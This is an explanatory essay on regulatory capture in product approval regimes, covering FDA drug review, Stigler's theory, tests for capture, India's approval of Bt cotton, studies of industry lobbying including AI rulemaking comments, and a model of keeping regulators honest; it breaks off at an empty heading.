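# Regulatory capture and fast-track approval of new products, from drugs and crops to frontier AI

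## Product approval, fast tracks and regulatory capture

Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product until a public authority has cleared it. Many governments regulate medicines, genetically modified crops and new aircraft designs this way. Most other goods go on sale first, and the authorities step in afterwards if something goes wrong. Every month of review costs the applicant money, so firms have long asked for review that is quick, predictable and handled by one office. Granting such requests can also serve the public by bringing useful products to market sooner. But it can serve the firm at the public's expense, and when an industry repeatedly and deliberately steers its regulator that way, economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture. The dispute now extends to AI, since in 2026 the United States set up a government review of some AI models before their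 release. Capture is hard to distinguish from honest regulation, and much of the research on it has made mistakes in doing so.

### From application to decision: a new drug

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may be sold. Federal law bars a firm from shipping a drug across state lines without an approved application, according to the FDA's answers to common questions. Most of the work is done before the firm applies. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case, estimates that the work before human trials takes three to six years, the trials take six to seven years, and the agency's review takes six to twelve months.

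The application must include everything the firm knows about the drug, from animal tests to the last large trial, along with the proposed label, safety updates and any studies from abroad. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review, and can refuse it if, for example, a required study is missing. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients, a medical officer and a statistician then review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and a supervisor in each discipline checks the work. Inspectors visit the trial sites to look for invented, manipulated or withheld data. A project manager compiles the reviews and the inspection report, the team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides.

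The FDA often does not give a plain yes or no. It may ask new questions about the existing data or require further studies, and some firms give up at that point. If the evidence raises unusual doubts, the FDA can call an advisory committee of outside experts, including a patient representative, and let the public comment. Even after a favourable finding, the firm and the agency must still agree on the wording of the label.

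### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

A reviewer can wrongly approve a harmful product or wrongly delay a good one. A mistaken refusal counts as a delay, possibly a permanent one. Longer study usually lowers the risk of wrongful approval but lengthens the delay, so an office with fixed staff and methods has to trade one error against the other.

Different people notice wrongful approvals and wrongful delays. After a wrongful approval, there are identifiable injured patients, doctors who report the injuries, lawsuits, and perhaps a legislative hearing on who signed the decision. A wrongful delay harms people the drug would have helped. Most of them never learn that it existed, and their deaths are recorded as deaths from the disease. Patient groups that follow a drug through its trials can anticipate the harm, but only the applicant is sure to notice the delay, because it can track its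 lost sales daily.

The official therefore faces two pressures, neither of which reflects the harm to patients. Fear of scandal encourages caution and the applicant pushes for speed, whether or not the drug is good. An industry's complaint that review is too slow is thus weak evidence that it is, though it would be just as careless to dismiss the complaint because of who makes it.

### The parts of a fast track

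A fast track, in the broad sense, is any arrangement that shortens review, for all applicants or for chosen ones. (The FDA also has a specific programme called Fast Track.) These arrangements use a few common tools. A single window is one office that takes the application and issues the decision in place of several authorities. A review deadline is a date by which the authority must decide or aims to decide; the FDA's goal for a standard drug application is ten months. A default rule determines whether a missed deadline leads to approval, refusal or further waiting. A user fee is a payment by applicants that funds the office reviewing their products. A priority lane gives chosen products a quicker review. The FDA's priority lane has a goal of six months and is reserved for drugs that offer a major advance or treat a condition that had no treatment.

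Governments often combine these parts in one bargain. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees and the FDA agreed to time frames for review. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current fees for fiscal year 2027 as $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and $416,857 a year for each drug on the market that the law covers. A small business can ask the agency to waive the fee on its first application. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the present law runs to September 2027. The FDA maintains in a leaflet that the programme has sped up access to new drugs while review has stayed as thorough as before. That may be true, but the agency has an interest in the claim because it receives the fees.

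### Why a small group outbids a large public

The best-known account of why regulation might favour the industries it regulates is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire their own regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. Later writers have made the article the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in it.

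Stigler began with the state's power to coerce. A government can tax, forbid and license, and an industry can profit from each. Control over who may enter a market keeps the gain among existing firms, while a cash subsidy attracts new firms that share it. Stigler's example was the American quotas on imported oil, which cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry, but the refiners did better with quotas because they would have had to split the cash with every new entrant.

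Voters put up with this because each of them lost so little. Five billion dollars, spread over roughly 200 million Americans, came to about $25 a head, and hardly anyone will study oil policy, let alone change a vote, for $25. Elections are also rare and bundle hundreds of issues together, so a voter who learns about one issue gets almost nothing in return. The refiners had enough at stake to supply what Stigler said a political party needs, which is votes and resources such as campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. A legislator who turns down ten large industries faces ten determined opponents at the next election, and cannot hold the seat with only the support of people who were each slightly against one of the ten schemes. Stigler thought that the very smallest industries, however, could not normally afford the expense of politics.

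Stigler's evidence was uneven, though some of it is striking. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk carrier start up since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler compared the states' weight limits in those years and found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler had included road quality to represent the public's worry about damage to highways, so his own equation allowed for some influence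 from the public interest. He conceded that his results on the licensing of occupations, such as barbering and dentistry, were not robust; more than half of those estimates were not statistically significant.

Later readers have accepted Stigler's mechanism but claimed less for it. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (ProMarket, 2022) collects essays on the theory by his admirers and critics, and one ProMarket contributor put overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Sam Peltzman, an economist who had extended the theory, now holds a less absolute version of it. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022), he accepts that a safety rule can do good on balance and still hold back competition. Drug approval is one example. Large established firms can afford the high cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators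 can, so the rule gives them an advantage even if they never asked for it.

Stigler also had little to say about campaigners who want regulation for its own sake. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace influence environmental law, and according to ProMarket, demand for a rule often begins with a real public concern that special interests then exploit. Economists call an alliance between moral campaigners and special interests "bootleggers and Baptists", a label that the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked the bans because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave the policy a respectable public case, and the bootleggers had a reason to pay the politicians. A campaign for faster drug approval can similarly combine patients who want treatment with firms that want earlier sales, though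 the firms' involvement does not mean the patients are wrong.

### A stricter test for capture

For decades, researchers repeated the theory of regulatory capture more often than they tested it. In a 2006 literature review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó found little empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2014 volume, Moss and Carpenter still thought his assessment was broadly correct, though less so each year.

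Part of the trouble lay in how people drew their inferences. Stigler had advised scholars to deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects: find out who gained, and you have found out what the law was for. The economist Roger Noll saw the flaw. All regulation shifts income from some people to others, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore define capture more narrowly. Regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and the industry must have brought this about by its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to show:

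- a defensible account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that evidence or argument could prove it mistaken;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most public accusations of regulatory capture offer far less evidence than the charge requires. Suppose a drug agency cuts its standard review from ten months to six after a campaign by manufacturers. To show capture, a critic must first establish the right balance between wrongful approval and wrongful delay, because otherwise no one can tell whether six months is too short. The critic must then show that decisions got worse by that standard, for example that the additional harmful drugs on the market did more damage than the earlier arrival of good ones prevented. Finally, the critic needs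 evidence that the campaign influenced the agency, which might have already planned the change.

Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board as probably the closest thing to a full demonstration of regulatory capture in the United States. Congressional hearings in 1975 included open accusations of cartel behaviour, but Carpenter and Moss still find proof that the airlines caused it elusive. They accept that such a high standard of proof will miss some real capture, but judge that false accusations are currently the more common mistake. The risk of missing real capture is not trivial, because much of the evidence of intent is in the firms' own files. An industry that lobbies discreetly will therefore escape a finding of capture more easily than one that lobbies in public.

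### Degrees and directions of capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes a regulation worse but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. They call it strong when the damage is so great that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. In their formula, B is the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss due to capture. The regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some cutoff η, and capture is strong if B − K − C falls below η. If benefits are 100, costs are 60 and the cutoff is zero, a loss of 30 to capture is weak because it leaves a net gain of 10, while a loss of 50 is strong because it leaves a net loss of 10.

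Under this definition, capture could be weak even if an industry dictated most of what an agency does, provided the agency still prevented enough harm. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture is rare. If they are right, captured regulation should usually be repaired, and the old Chicago school prescription of abolishing it would usually lose a net benefit.

Firms can use their influence over a regulator to tighten rules or to weaken them. Stigler worried about entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases in which firms get rules weakened or feebly enforced to save the cost of compliance. They think corrosive capture is probably now more common than entry-barrier capture, especially in health, safety and environmental regulation. Abolishing the rules would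 hardly cure it, since the firms wanted weaker rules. France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

An approval office is open to both kinds of capture. A firm whose product is already on sale gains when review is slow and expensive for its rivals, while a firm awaiting approval gains when review is quick and light. A large manufacturer is usually in both positions at once, so it may defend a demanding standard of proof in public while asking for a faster route for its own products. A critic who looks for only one kind of capture will miss the other. The older worry about entry barriers persists in writing on new technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for one technology, including generative AI, tend to entrench incumbents because the largest firms are the best organised to shape them. This applies Stigler's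 reasoning to a new industry and is a good reason to watch who drafts such a law, but whether a given law is captured has to be shown case by case.

### Other explanations for a decision that pleases industry

When a drug is good and the evidence for it is sound, the manufacturer wants approval and patients need it. Their interests diverge mainly when the evidence is doubtful or the review is careless. A captured office would therefore probably have a record of decisions that pleased applicants, but so would an honest office with good applicants.

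Observers can easily see regulatory capture where there is little evidence of it. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which spared existing stations new competition. Scholars long treated the decision as a classic case of capture, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence in the historical record that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Broadcasters had little need to, because every major interested group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the refusal as a way to keep costs down and reception good.

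Formal models give reason for the same caution. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Carpenter, and by Carpenter and Michael Ting, in which approval regulation gives large firms an advantage even though nobody has captured the regulator. One possible reason is that an office that has handled a company's last ten applications knows how far to trust the company's data, and can clear the eleventh sooner than the first application from a company it doesn't know.

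Officials may also have been persuaded by a good argument. Companies know more about their products than anyone else, and they share some of that knowledge when they lobby. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry that can influence an official in two ways: one only shifts the official's preferences, while the other also supplies information that improves the policy. In the model, the chance to win the official over can lead the industry to provide more information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty reaches a related conclusion about technically complex fields, where regulators who pursue the public interest may still end up with policies that favour industry because they depend on it for expertise. Such a policy can be better for the public than a ban or no regulation at all. To tell persuasion from capture, someone with no stake in the outcome would have to check whether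 the argument holds up.

The push for industry-friendly regulation sometimes comes from elected leaders. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators treated the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, as a textbook case of capture. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency found industry influence, but also found that voters and legislators had wanted a pro-industry policy and had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. In mine safety, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees had their own effect on enforcement, separate from anything the industry did. A government that wins an election on a promise of faster approvals and then delivers them has not obviously been captured, though the case would be different if the industry had written the promise.

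Understaffing produces much the same symptoms as capture. An office with too few reviewers must either let applications pile up or review each one less closely, and applicants may welcome a superficial review whether or not they helped cause it. If reviews become more thorough once the budget allows more hiring, understaffing is the more likely explanation, unless the industry had lobbied to keep the budget low.

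Politicians may also have started the exchange themselves, a practice the legal scholar Fred McChesney named "rent extraction" in 1987. In Stigler's account, government creates "rents" (profits above the competitive level) for producers who ask for them. McChesney's *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* examined what politicians can gain from the bargain. A politician can threaten a costly rule and drop it once the firms have contributed money or support, so the firms pay to keep what they already had. Discretion over the timing of approvals offers similar leverage, since a delay costs the applicant money even if the product is eventually approved. A review of McChesney's later book for the Independent Institute stresses that his theory supplements Stigler's rather than replacing it. Because both kinds of exchange can look the same from outside, with a payment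 followed by a favorable decision, an investigator needs to establish whether the firms' request or the politician's threat came before the payment.

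## Industry influence before a rule is proposed

Firms and politicians usually do their bargaining before any public record begins. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from the public, and then issues the final rule. Researchers can read thousands of these comments, but they know much less about the months or years before the proposal, when officials decide what the problem is and write the first text. Influence at that stage is a form of agenda-setting because it affects which problems and options officials consider.

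### From a complaint to a draft

An industry that wants faster approval can begin by defining the problem, usually as delay. An approval office may be slow, careless or both, but officials who hear mainly about delay will concentrate on saving time. The industry then supplies a draft, such as a white paper or a list of amendments, which an overworked official can use at once. Next it involves officials in the writing, so that they remove whatever their ministry would never accept and come to see the text as partly their own. When the government opens a formal consultation, it starts from that text, and everyone else has to argue for changes to it.

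None of this requires bribery or even bad faith. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee argues that officials welcome early help because they lack two kinds of information. One is technical: data, studies and industry standards. The other is political: who will oppose a rule, how strongly, and which provisions will prove hard to apply. Firms have both, and a private conversation lets an official question them in a way that a written submission does not. ("Ex parte" contacts are private, off-the-record talks between officials and outsiders about a rule.)

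American law makes it harder to change a rule substantially once it has been proposed. Courts often object when a final rule goes beyond the scope of the published proposal, so a group that wants something quite different may have to persuade the agency to start again. A group can also lobby early to persuade officials to drop an idea it opposes, which Yackee calls agenda blocking. The public may never learn that officials were considering the idea.

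### The Indian White Paper

India's biotechnology industry went through most of these steps around 2001. Peter Newell's *Biotech firms, biotech politics* (2003) describes the lobbying, based on interviews with company managers, officials and activists. Ian Scoones's companion study, *Regulatory manoeuvres* (2003), covers the approval of the country's first genetically modified crop and draws on more than 300 interviews.

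The 1989 rules created six kinds of committee, as Biswajit Dhar describes in *Regulating Biotechnology in India*, and two of them mattered most for a new crop. The Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation, under the Department of Biotechnology, supervised research and field trials. The Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, under the Ministry of Environment and Forests, decided whether anyone could grow the crop commercially.

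These rules show that a ready draft can have a lasting influence. A small group that included a department adviser and two scientists wrote them, and one member told Scoones that the other officials "just signed". The group took the structure of the committees largely from guidelines by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, which saved time for civil servants on a tight schedule. Revisions in 1994 and 1998 made mostly minor changes, and India was still using the system more than a decade after it was written.

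By then, companies were complaining of too many agencies, unclear responsibilities, and committees whose irregular meetings made firms miss planting seasons. The All India Biotech Association, which represented multinationals and Indian firms, made these complaints bluntly in a 2000 report, and its relations with the Department of Biotechnology soured for a while.

The Confederation of Indian Industry, the most powerful business group in the debate, was more careful. Its members were over 4,000 companies that accounted for 80 per cent of investment in India. Its White Paper on biotechnology regulation, which Scoones dates to 2002, called for a "single window" for approvals, with decisions made within three months. The confederation wanted an agency that was "industry-friendly", had experts on every relevant subject and decided by consensus, and it held up the American system as a model. According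 to Scoones, the White Paper also proposed different approving bodies for different types of product, which would have kept medical biotechnology out of the dispute over crops. A "single window" could therefore mean a separate office for each type of product.

The confederation wanted to avoid the other association's mistake, so it involved officials while it was still writing the paper. Newell reports that this early government "buy-in" secured the paper's impact. Both sides could air their concerns in workshops. Involving officials clearly helped the confederation, because those who had worked on the paper would find it awkward to dismiss. The officials could also have used the meetings to persuade the industry to drop its worst ideas, but Newell's account does not make clear how much they did so.

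### Committee seats, closed rooms and China

The confederation also sat on all 25 of the environment ministry's committees that dealt with matters of concern to its members. Its senior figures told Newell that the government consulted them on 99 per cent of new policies, and one even claimed that "we write the legislation". They had reason to exaggerate, because the confederation's members paid for influence. Its role on the committees that judged new crops is less clear. Newell says it had a seat on the trials committee, but Dhar lists only public research councils and experts serving in a personal capacity. The confederation itself thought that industry needed a higher profile there.

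Some of the most useful meetings were closed. In April 2001 a seed industry association held a seminar for seed and biotechnology companies. Manju Sharma, the top civil servant in India's Department of Biotechnology, said in her keynote speech that the government had tried to streamline approval. She told the audience to assume that genetically modified cotton, which was still under review, would be "in the hands of the farmers very soon". That July the confederation organised a conference called "Biotechnology on the fast track: realising regulatory reform".

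The research institute TERI offered the industry a more respectable-looking way to exert influence. It invited researchers, campaign groups and firms, including Monsanto, to dialogues that produced recommendations for clearer procedures and shorter approval times. TERI had seats on all the department's committees and was working with Monsanto on a mustard rich in vitamin A. Its recommendations lent support to the industry's claim that people well outside it wanted faster approval. Some of them probably did, but TERI had chosen who took part in the dialogues.

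The industry's favourite argument was that India would lose out to China, where farmers had been able to grow genetically modified cotton since 1996–97. The confederation warned that investors were "waiting and watching" for a signal on approvals. P. K. Ghosh, the department's adviser and the secretary of the trials committee, agreed, telling Newell that India had "lost the bus" when it stalled on Monsanto's cotton in 1993. Newell found the comparison weak because the two countries differed in public research, the strength of organised opposition and dependence on foreign buyers. Enthusiasm in China had also cooled by 2003, which made the threat to move investment there less credible, but Indian officials kept repeating the argument.

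The Department of Biotechnology was receptive to this argument, since its formal mission was to both promote and regulate biotechnology. It also competed with other departments for money, and the industry's optimistic forecasts strengthened its case with the Planning Commission, which influenced the budget. Sharma endorsed a much-disputed forecast that the Indian biotechnology market would reach $2.5 billion by 2001. Newell noticed a seed company's calendar on Ghosh's wall and a Monsanto diary on another official's desk, but these prove very little. The department's double mission matters more, because officials who share an industry's goals may act much like officials under its influence, even if nobody has lobbied them.

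### Twelve years of Bt cotton

Bt cotton carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, caterpillars that can devastate a crop. Cotton accounted for about half, by value, of the pesticides Indian farmers used, so a plant that needed less spraying was appealing.

Monsanto, the American company that held the patent, approached the Indian government in 1990. The government turned it down in 1993 because the fees for the technology were too high. In 1995 the Department of Biotechnology allowed Mahyco, a well-respected Indian seed company, to import 100 grams of seed under an agreement with Monsanto. Mahyco crossed the plants with Indian varieties and began trials in 1996. In 1998 Monsanto bought 26 per cent of Mahyco, and the trials committee approved 40 trials in nine states. That November, activists in Karnataka burned trial crops in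 a campaign called "Cremate Monsanto". The state government of Andhra Pradesh, annoyed that nobody had kept it properly informed, banned the trials.

The trials committee asked for about ten more trials in 1999 and gave clearance in May 2000. In July the approval committee allowed large-scale trials on 85 hectares and seed production on another 150. In June 2001, two months after Sharma's assurance to the industry, the approval committee declined to approve commercial sale and wanted another year of trials. This time the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, a public body, ran its own trials at 11 sites in six states and found the cotton economic and effective. Scoones thinks the council's involvement ended several years of argument inside the committees.

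While the committee deliberated, news broke that farmers in Gujarat had been growing unapproved Bt cotton, by some estimates on 10,000 hectares or more. A local company, Navbharat Seeds, had supplied it. The environment ministry ordered the crop destroyed and the police arrested the company's managing director, but the ministry could do little in practice.

On 26 March 2002 the committee approved three Bt cotton varieties for three years in six states, but withheld approval from a fourth, meant for the north. It attached a long list of conditions, which Dhar sets out. Farmers had to surround each field with ordinary cotton, covering at least five rows or a fifth of the sown area, whichever was more. Mahyco had to check every year whether bollworms were becoming resistant.

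### Access without proof of capture

Newell concedes that the industry's influence is almost impossible to measure precisely. His own evidence is a reason for caution, because nearly twelve years passed between Monsanto's first approach and the approval, and a government captured by the biotechnology industry would presumably have acted faster. Some biotechnology companies believed that pesticide makers, who stood to lose sales, had captured the government instead and caused the delays, but neither Newell nor Scoones found proof of this.

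The environment ministry also resisted the industry. The biotechnology firms wanted crops approved on the basis of American and European trials, but the ministry's officials refused, and they thought the industry's lobbying excessive. Campaign groups went to this ministry first because they expected a better hearing. One official admitted that things happened only when industry pushed, though the reason may have been slow bureaucracy as much as the firms' power.

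The industry was also divided. Small seed companies worried about competition and doubted that genetically modified crops suited India. Some start-ups wanted the states to take more decisions, which conflicted with the call for a single window in Delhi. Other companies resented Monsanto for its aggressive tactics, and a member of one seed association thought Monsanto had set biotechnology in India back by a decade. Even the groups that agreed on faster approval did not get what they asked for in the period Newell covered. In March 2003 another business federation was still calling for a single window, and a bill for a single authority came only later.

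The Indian case offers strong evidence of deliberate action by industry, which is part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, but little evidence of a harmful shift in policy, because observers could not agree whether approval had been a mistake. The council's trials had favoured Bt cotton, but drought then made the first commercial season a poor test, and rival surveys disagreed about whether the crop had succeeded. Farmers in Gujarat had bought the illegal seed eagerly, which suggests that the long review hurt them. Their eagerness is not evidence of whether the pollen would spread or the bollworms adapt.

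Newell's interviews do support a narrower complaint about whom the government consulted. When it considered changes to its biosafety rules, it reportedly consulted a fairly closed group of sympathetic researchers and campaigners and left out most critics. An official who hears one side may still reach the right decision, but is less likely to find out when it is wrong. The case establishes that access was unequal, but not whether regulators were captured.

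### How often early lobbying works

To learn how common such influence is, Yackee studied 19 American rules from seven transport agencies, on subjects such as bridge inspections, school buses and reports of vehicle defects. All had begun with an "advance notice", in which the agency puts questions to the public before it drafts a proposal. The notices drew 619 comments. Yackee sampled 230 of them, and her team interviewed 133 of the commenters by telephone. Coders recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less government involvement than the notice had suggested, and whether the agency's next document moved in that direction.

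Of the 126 people who answered the question, 49 reported private contact with officials before the agency published its proposal. Most of those contacts included a face-to-face meeting, and 25 of the 49 people thought they had a moderate to large effect on the rule. Commenters got the direction of change they wanted in 91 of 133 cases, and in 68 of those the change was towards less regulation. After allowing for formal comments and other routes of influence, Yackee concluded that private contacts sometimes influenced the content of proposals. She also found suggestive evidence that these contacts helped to stop some of the 19 rules, seven of which never became final.

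The study is good evidence that early private lobbying is common among active commenters and sometimes works, but weak evidence of how often it decides the outcome. Lobbyists reported their own influence, and one who got the desired rule may well credit a phone call that made no difference. The coding captured only the direction of a change, so a trivial concession could count as much as a large one. Rules with advance notices are also a minority. Between 1995 and 2006, agencies began 647 rules that way and issued 6,146 final rules through notice and comment. The sample excluded anyone who lobbied privately but never filed a comment, though Yackee expected few such people because a written comment helps a group challenge the rule in court later.

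### Comments after publication

Business also has an advantage once the proposal is public. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias.

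Susan Webb Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress reduced the influence of interest groups. Narrow technical rules, which seldom interest legislators, may therefore be the easiest for an industry to influence. Rules for approving products are often of this kind.

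Early access to regulators is valuable, but a firm that fails to shape the first draft of a rule can lobby again when the White House reviews it. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations at this stage. More lobbying went with more changes to the text, and rules were likely to change significantly when business groups lobbied unopposed (Haeder and Yackee, *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*, The Regulatory Review, 2020). The study found no similarly strong effect for public interest groups, but those groups lobbied alone in only a handful of cases.

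One theory of influence, "information capture", holds that an industry can overwhelm its regulator with technical material that nobody else has the means to check. If AI companies did this through public comments, their comments should be unusually heavy with evidence. The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found roughly the opposite.

They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies. After removing short comments, duplicates and supplementary files, they kept 2,664. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers checked its work against a set of comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter while holding the length of the comment constant:

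- Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did.
- Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.
- Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.
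- Citing one's own work was common in every group except individuals, for whom the study gives no figure. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of it, and only ten of those were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This conclusion covers only public comments, but AI companies also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press. The study counts citations but does not measure their effect on rules, and many of the proceedings had not led to a rule. A citation count is also a poor measure of quality, and a company can supply valuable data of its own without citing anyone. Businesses may put less work into public comments because they can make their case in private, but the study could not test this.

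An agency may respond to a comment without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Love's explanation is that a careful reply helps the agency defend the rule in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company will therefore overestimate how often the company got what it wanted.

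### Logs and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to record early contacts. Once a rule has been proposed, many US departments restrict private talks about it, and some, such as the Department of Transportation, require officials to put a summary of any talk in the public file. Yackee found no similar restriction before the proposal, when officials are still deciding what it will contain. The major openness laws do not fill this gap well. *Rulemaking in the Shade* lists four, covering rulemaking procedure, advisory committees, access to documents and open meetings, and explains that they work largely by letting people comment on proposed rules and by putting information on the record.

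A useful log would begin when an agency starts work on a subject. It would name the people who met, give the date, state what the outsiders asked for and attach any text they supplied. The text is probably the most valuable part, because a reader could compare an industry's draft with the government's and see what the government kept. In the Indian case, such a log would have shown which officials worked on the White Paper and what they changed, though not whether the changes were good.

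Agencies can adopt a policy of openness without a new law. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, promised in 1983 that it would operate "in a fishbowl", and a later administrator, Lisa Jackson, renewed the promise. Richard Murphy, in *Enhancing the Role of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency* (2012), presents openness before a rule is proposed as a way to strengthen groups that seldom take part at that stage. But one administrator's promise does not bind the next. Openness also helps only groups with the staff to read the log and respond, and most of the public has no such group working on, say, the deadline for a crop trial.

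Officials can also invite everyone to contribute early, through an advance notice or an open committee. This is fairer than a closed seminar, but it does not replace private lobbying. Every rule in Yackee's sample began with an advance notice, yet well over a third of the commenters who answered her survey reported private contacts. Of the people she surveyed, 84 per cent came from interest groups.

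Publishing the evidence behind a decision would help outsiders check it. In India, campaigners demanded the results of the Bt cotton trials, and in February 2003 a meeting of ministries agreed to release them. Scoones reports that commercial confidentiality would still keep key data secret, such as how much of the insecticidal protein the plants produced. Applicants do have legitimate secrets, so a rule requiring publication needs someone other than the applicant to decide what counts as a trade secret.

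Yackee warns that officials may not log every contact, even where the rules require it, and that an entry may be too vague to show what the lobbyist wanted. Business people in Bangalore told Newell that they valued social clubs as places to influence state officials, and officials are unlikely to log a conversation over dinner. Strict logging rules could push more discussion into such places, or discourage a small company from warning frankly that a draft will not work. Agenda blocking is even harder to record. Agencies usually open a public file for a rule they intend to propose, so if a lobbyist persuades them to abandon the idea early enough, there may be no file in which to log the meeting.

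## Close ties between officials and applicants

After applying for approval of a product, a company may deal with the same few officials for years. This contact is useful because reviewers need to understand the product and the company needs to know what evidence they will accept. It can also bias the decision if a reviewer hopes for a later job in the industry, has worked too closely on the application to judge it impartially, or has come to share the industry's outlook.

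Later jobs appear in career records and joint work appears in the agency's files, but a shared outlook is harder to detect because the official sincerely believes the decision is right. The legal scholar James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in his chapter on American financial regulators before the 2008 financial crisis, published in Carpenter and Moss's 2014 volume. He argued that officials lean towards the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people in their own social circles. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), an overview of research, cites a similar worry that the revolving door among division heads at the US Securities and Exchange Commission may expose regulators to cultural bias.

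Kwak's idea is plausible but hard to test, because an official may agree with the industry on the merits. A researcher would have to find officials who accepted an argument from an insider after rejecting the same argument from a stranger.

### What honesty has to be worth

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models what it takes to keep an official honest when a firm can reward silence. The model has three parties: a monopoly, an agency that supervises it, and a legislature that relies on the agency's reports. If the legislature cannot tell whether the monopoly's costs are low or high, a low-cost monopoly can claim high costs and keep the difference. The agency sometimes discovers the truth, and can then either report it with proof or claim to have found nothing.

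The argument runs in four steps:

1. The official learns something that the firm wants hidden.
2. The firm will pay for concealment, up to the full amount that concealment is worth to it.
3. Part of the payment is lost on the way. A bribe carries the risk of prison, and a favour is often worth less to the official than it costs the firm.
4. The public must therefore make an honest report worth at least as much to the official as the best favour the firm could deliver.

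In the 1988 working-paper version, Laffont and Tirole write the firm's gain from concealment as Φ and its cost of giving the official one dollar's worth of benefit as 1 + λ. The official's reward for honesty must then be at least Φ / (1 + λ).

The same reasoning applies to a drug reviewer who finds a serious flaw in a trial. Suppose early approval is worth $50 million to the company if the flaw stays hidden, and a fifth of any favour's value reaches the reviewer, so that 1 + λ equals 5. The company can then give the reviewer at most $10 million of benefit, so reporting the flaw must be worth at least $10 million more to the reviewer than hiding it.

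No government pays reviewers on that scale. Conscience and the fear of prosecution close much of the gap, and the model treats them as reducing what a favour is worth to the reviewer. If the reviewer benefited by only a hundredth of the favour's value, the necessary reward would fall to $500,000. The government can also reduce what the firm stands to gain, which is the model's main recommendation. The legislature in Laffont and Tirole's model does this by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, accepting some inefficiency in exchange for honest reports. An approval office might allow a product's release in stages. If the first stage were worth only $5 million to the company, the reward could fall to $1 million, although some patients would have to wait for the later stages.

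The model also differs from Stigler's account of who has power. In Stigler's account, the group that has the most at stake and can organise most easily gains influence. Laffont and Tirole add that a group has more power when it wants information hidden. Customers who would gain from an honest report have no reason to pay the agency to suppress it, so in the model they have no influence even if they are well organised. Two opposed groups can also make matters worse when both want the same information hidden. A polluting firm may want to hide its costs to protect its profits, while its neighbours want them hidden because a poorly informed legislature will order less production.

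Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature itself serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. They also treat favours as if they were money, although the favours they list include friendship and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. Their model gives the size of the temptation, but finding out how often officials yield to it requires data.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

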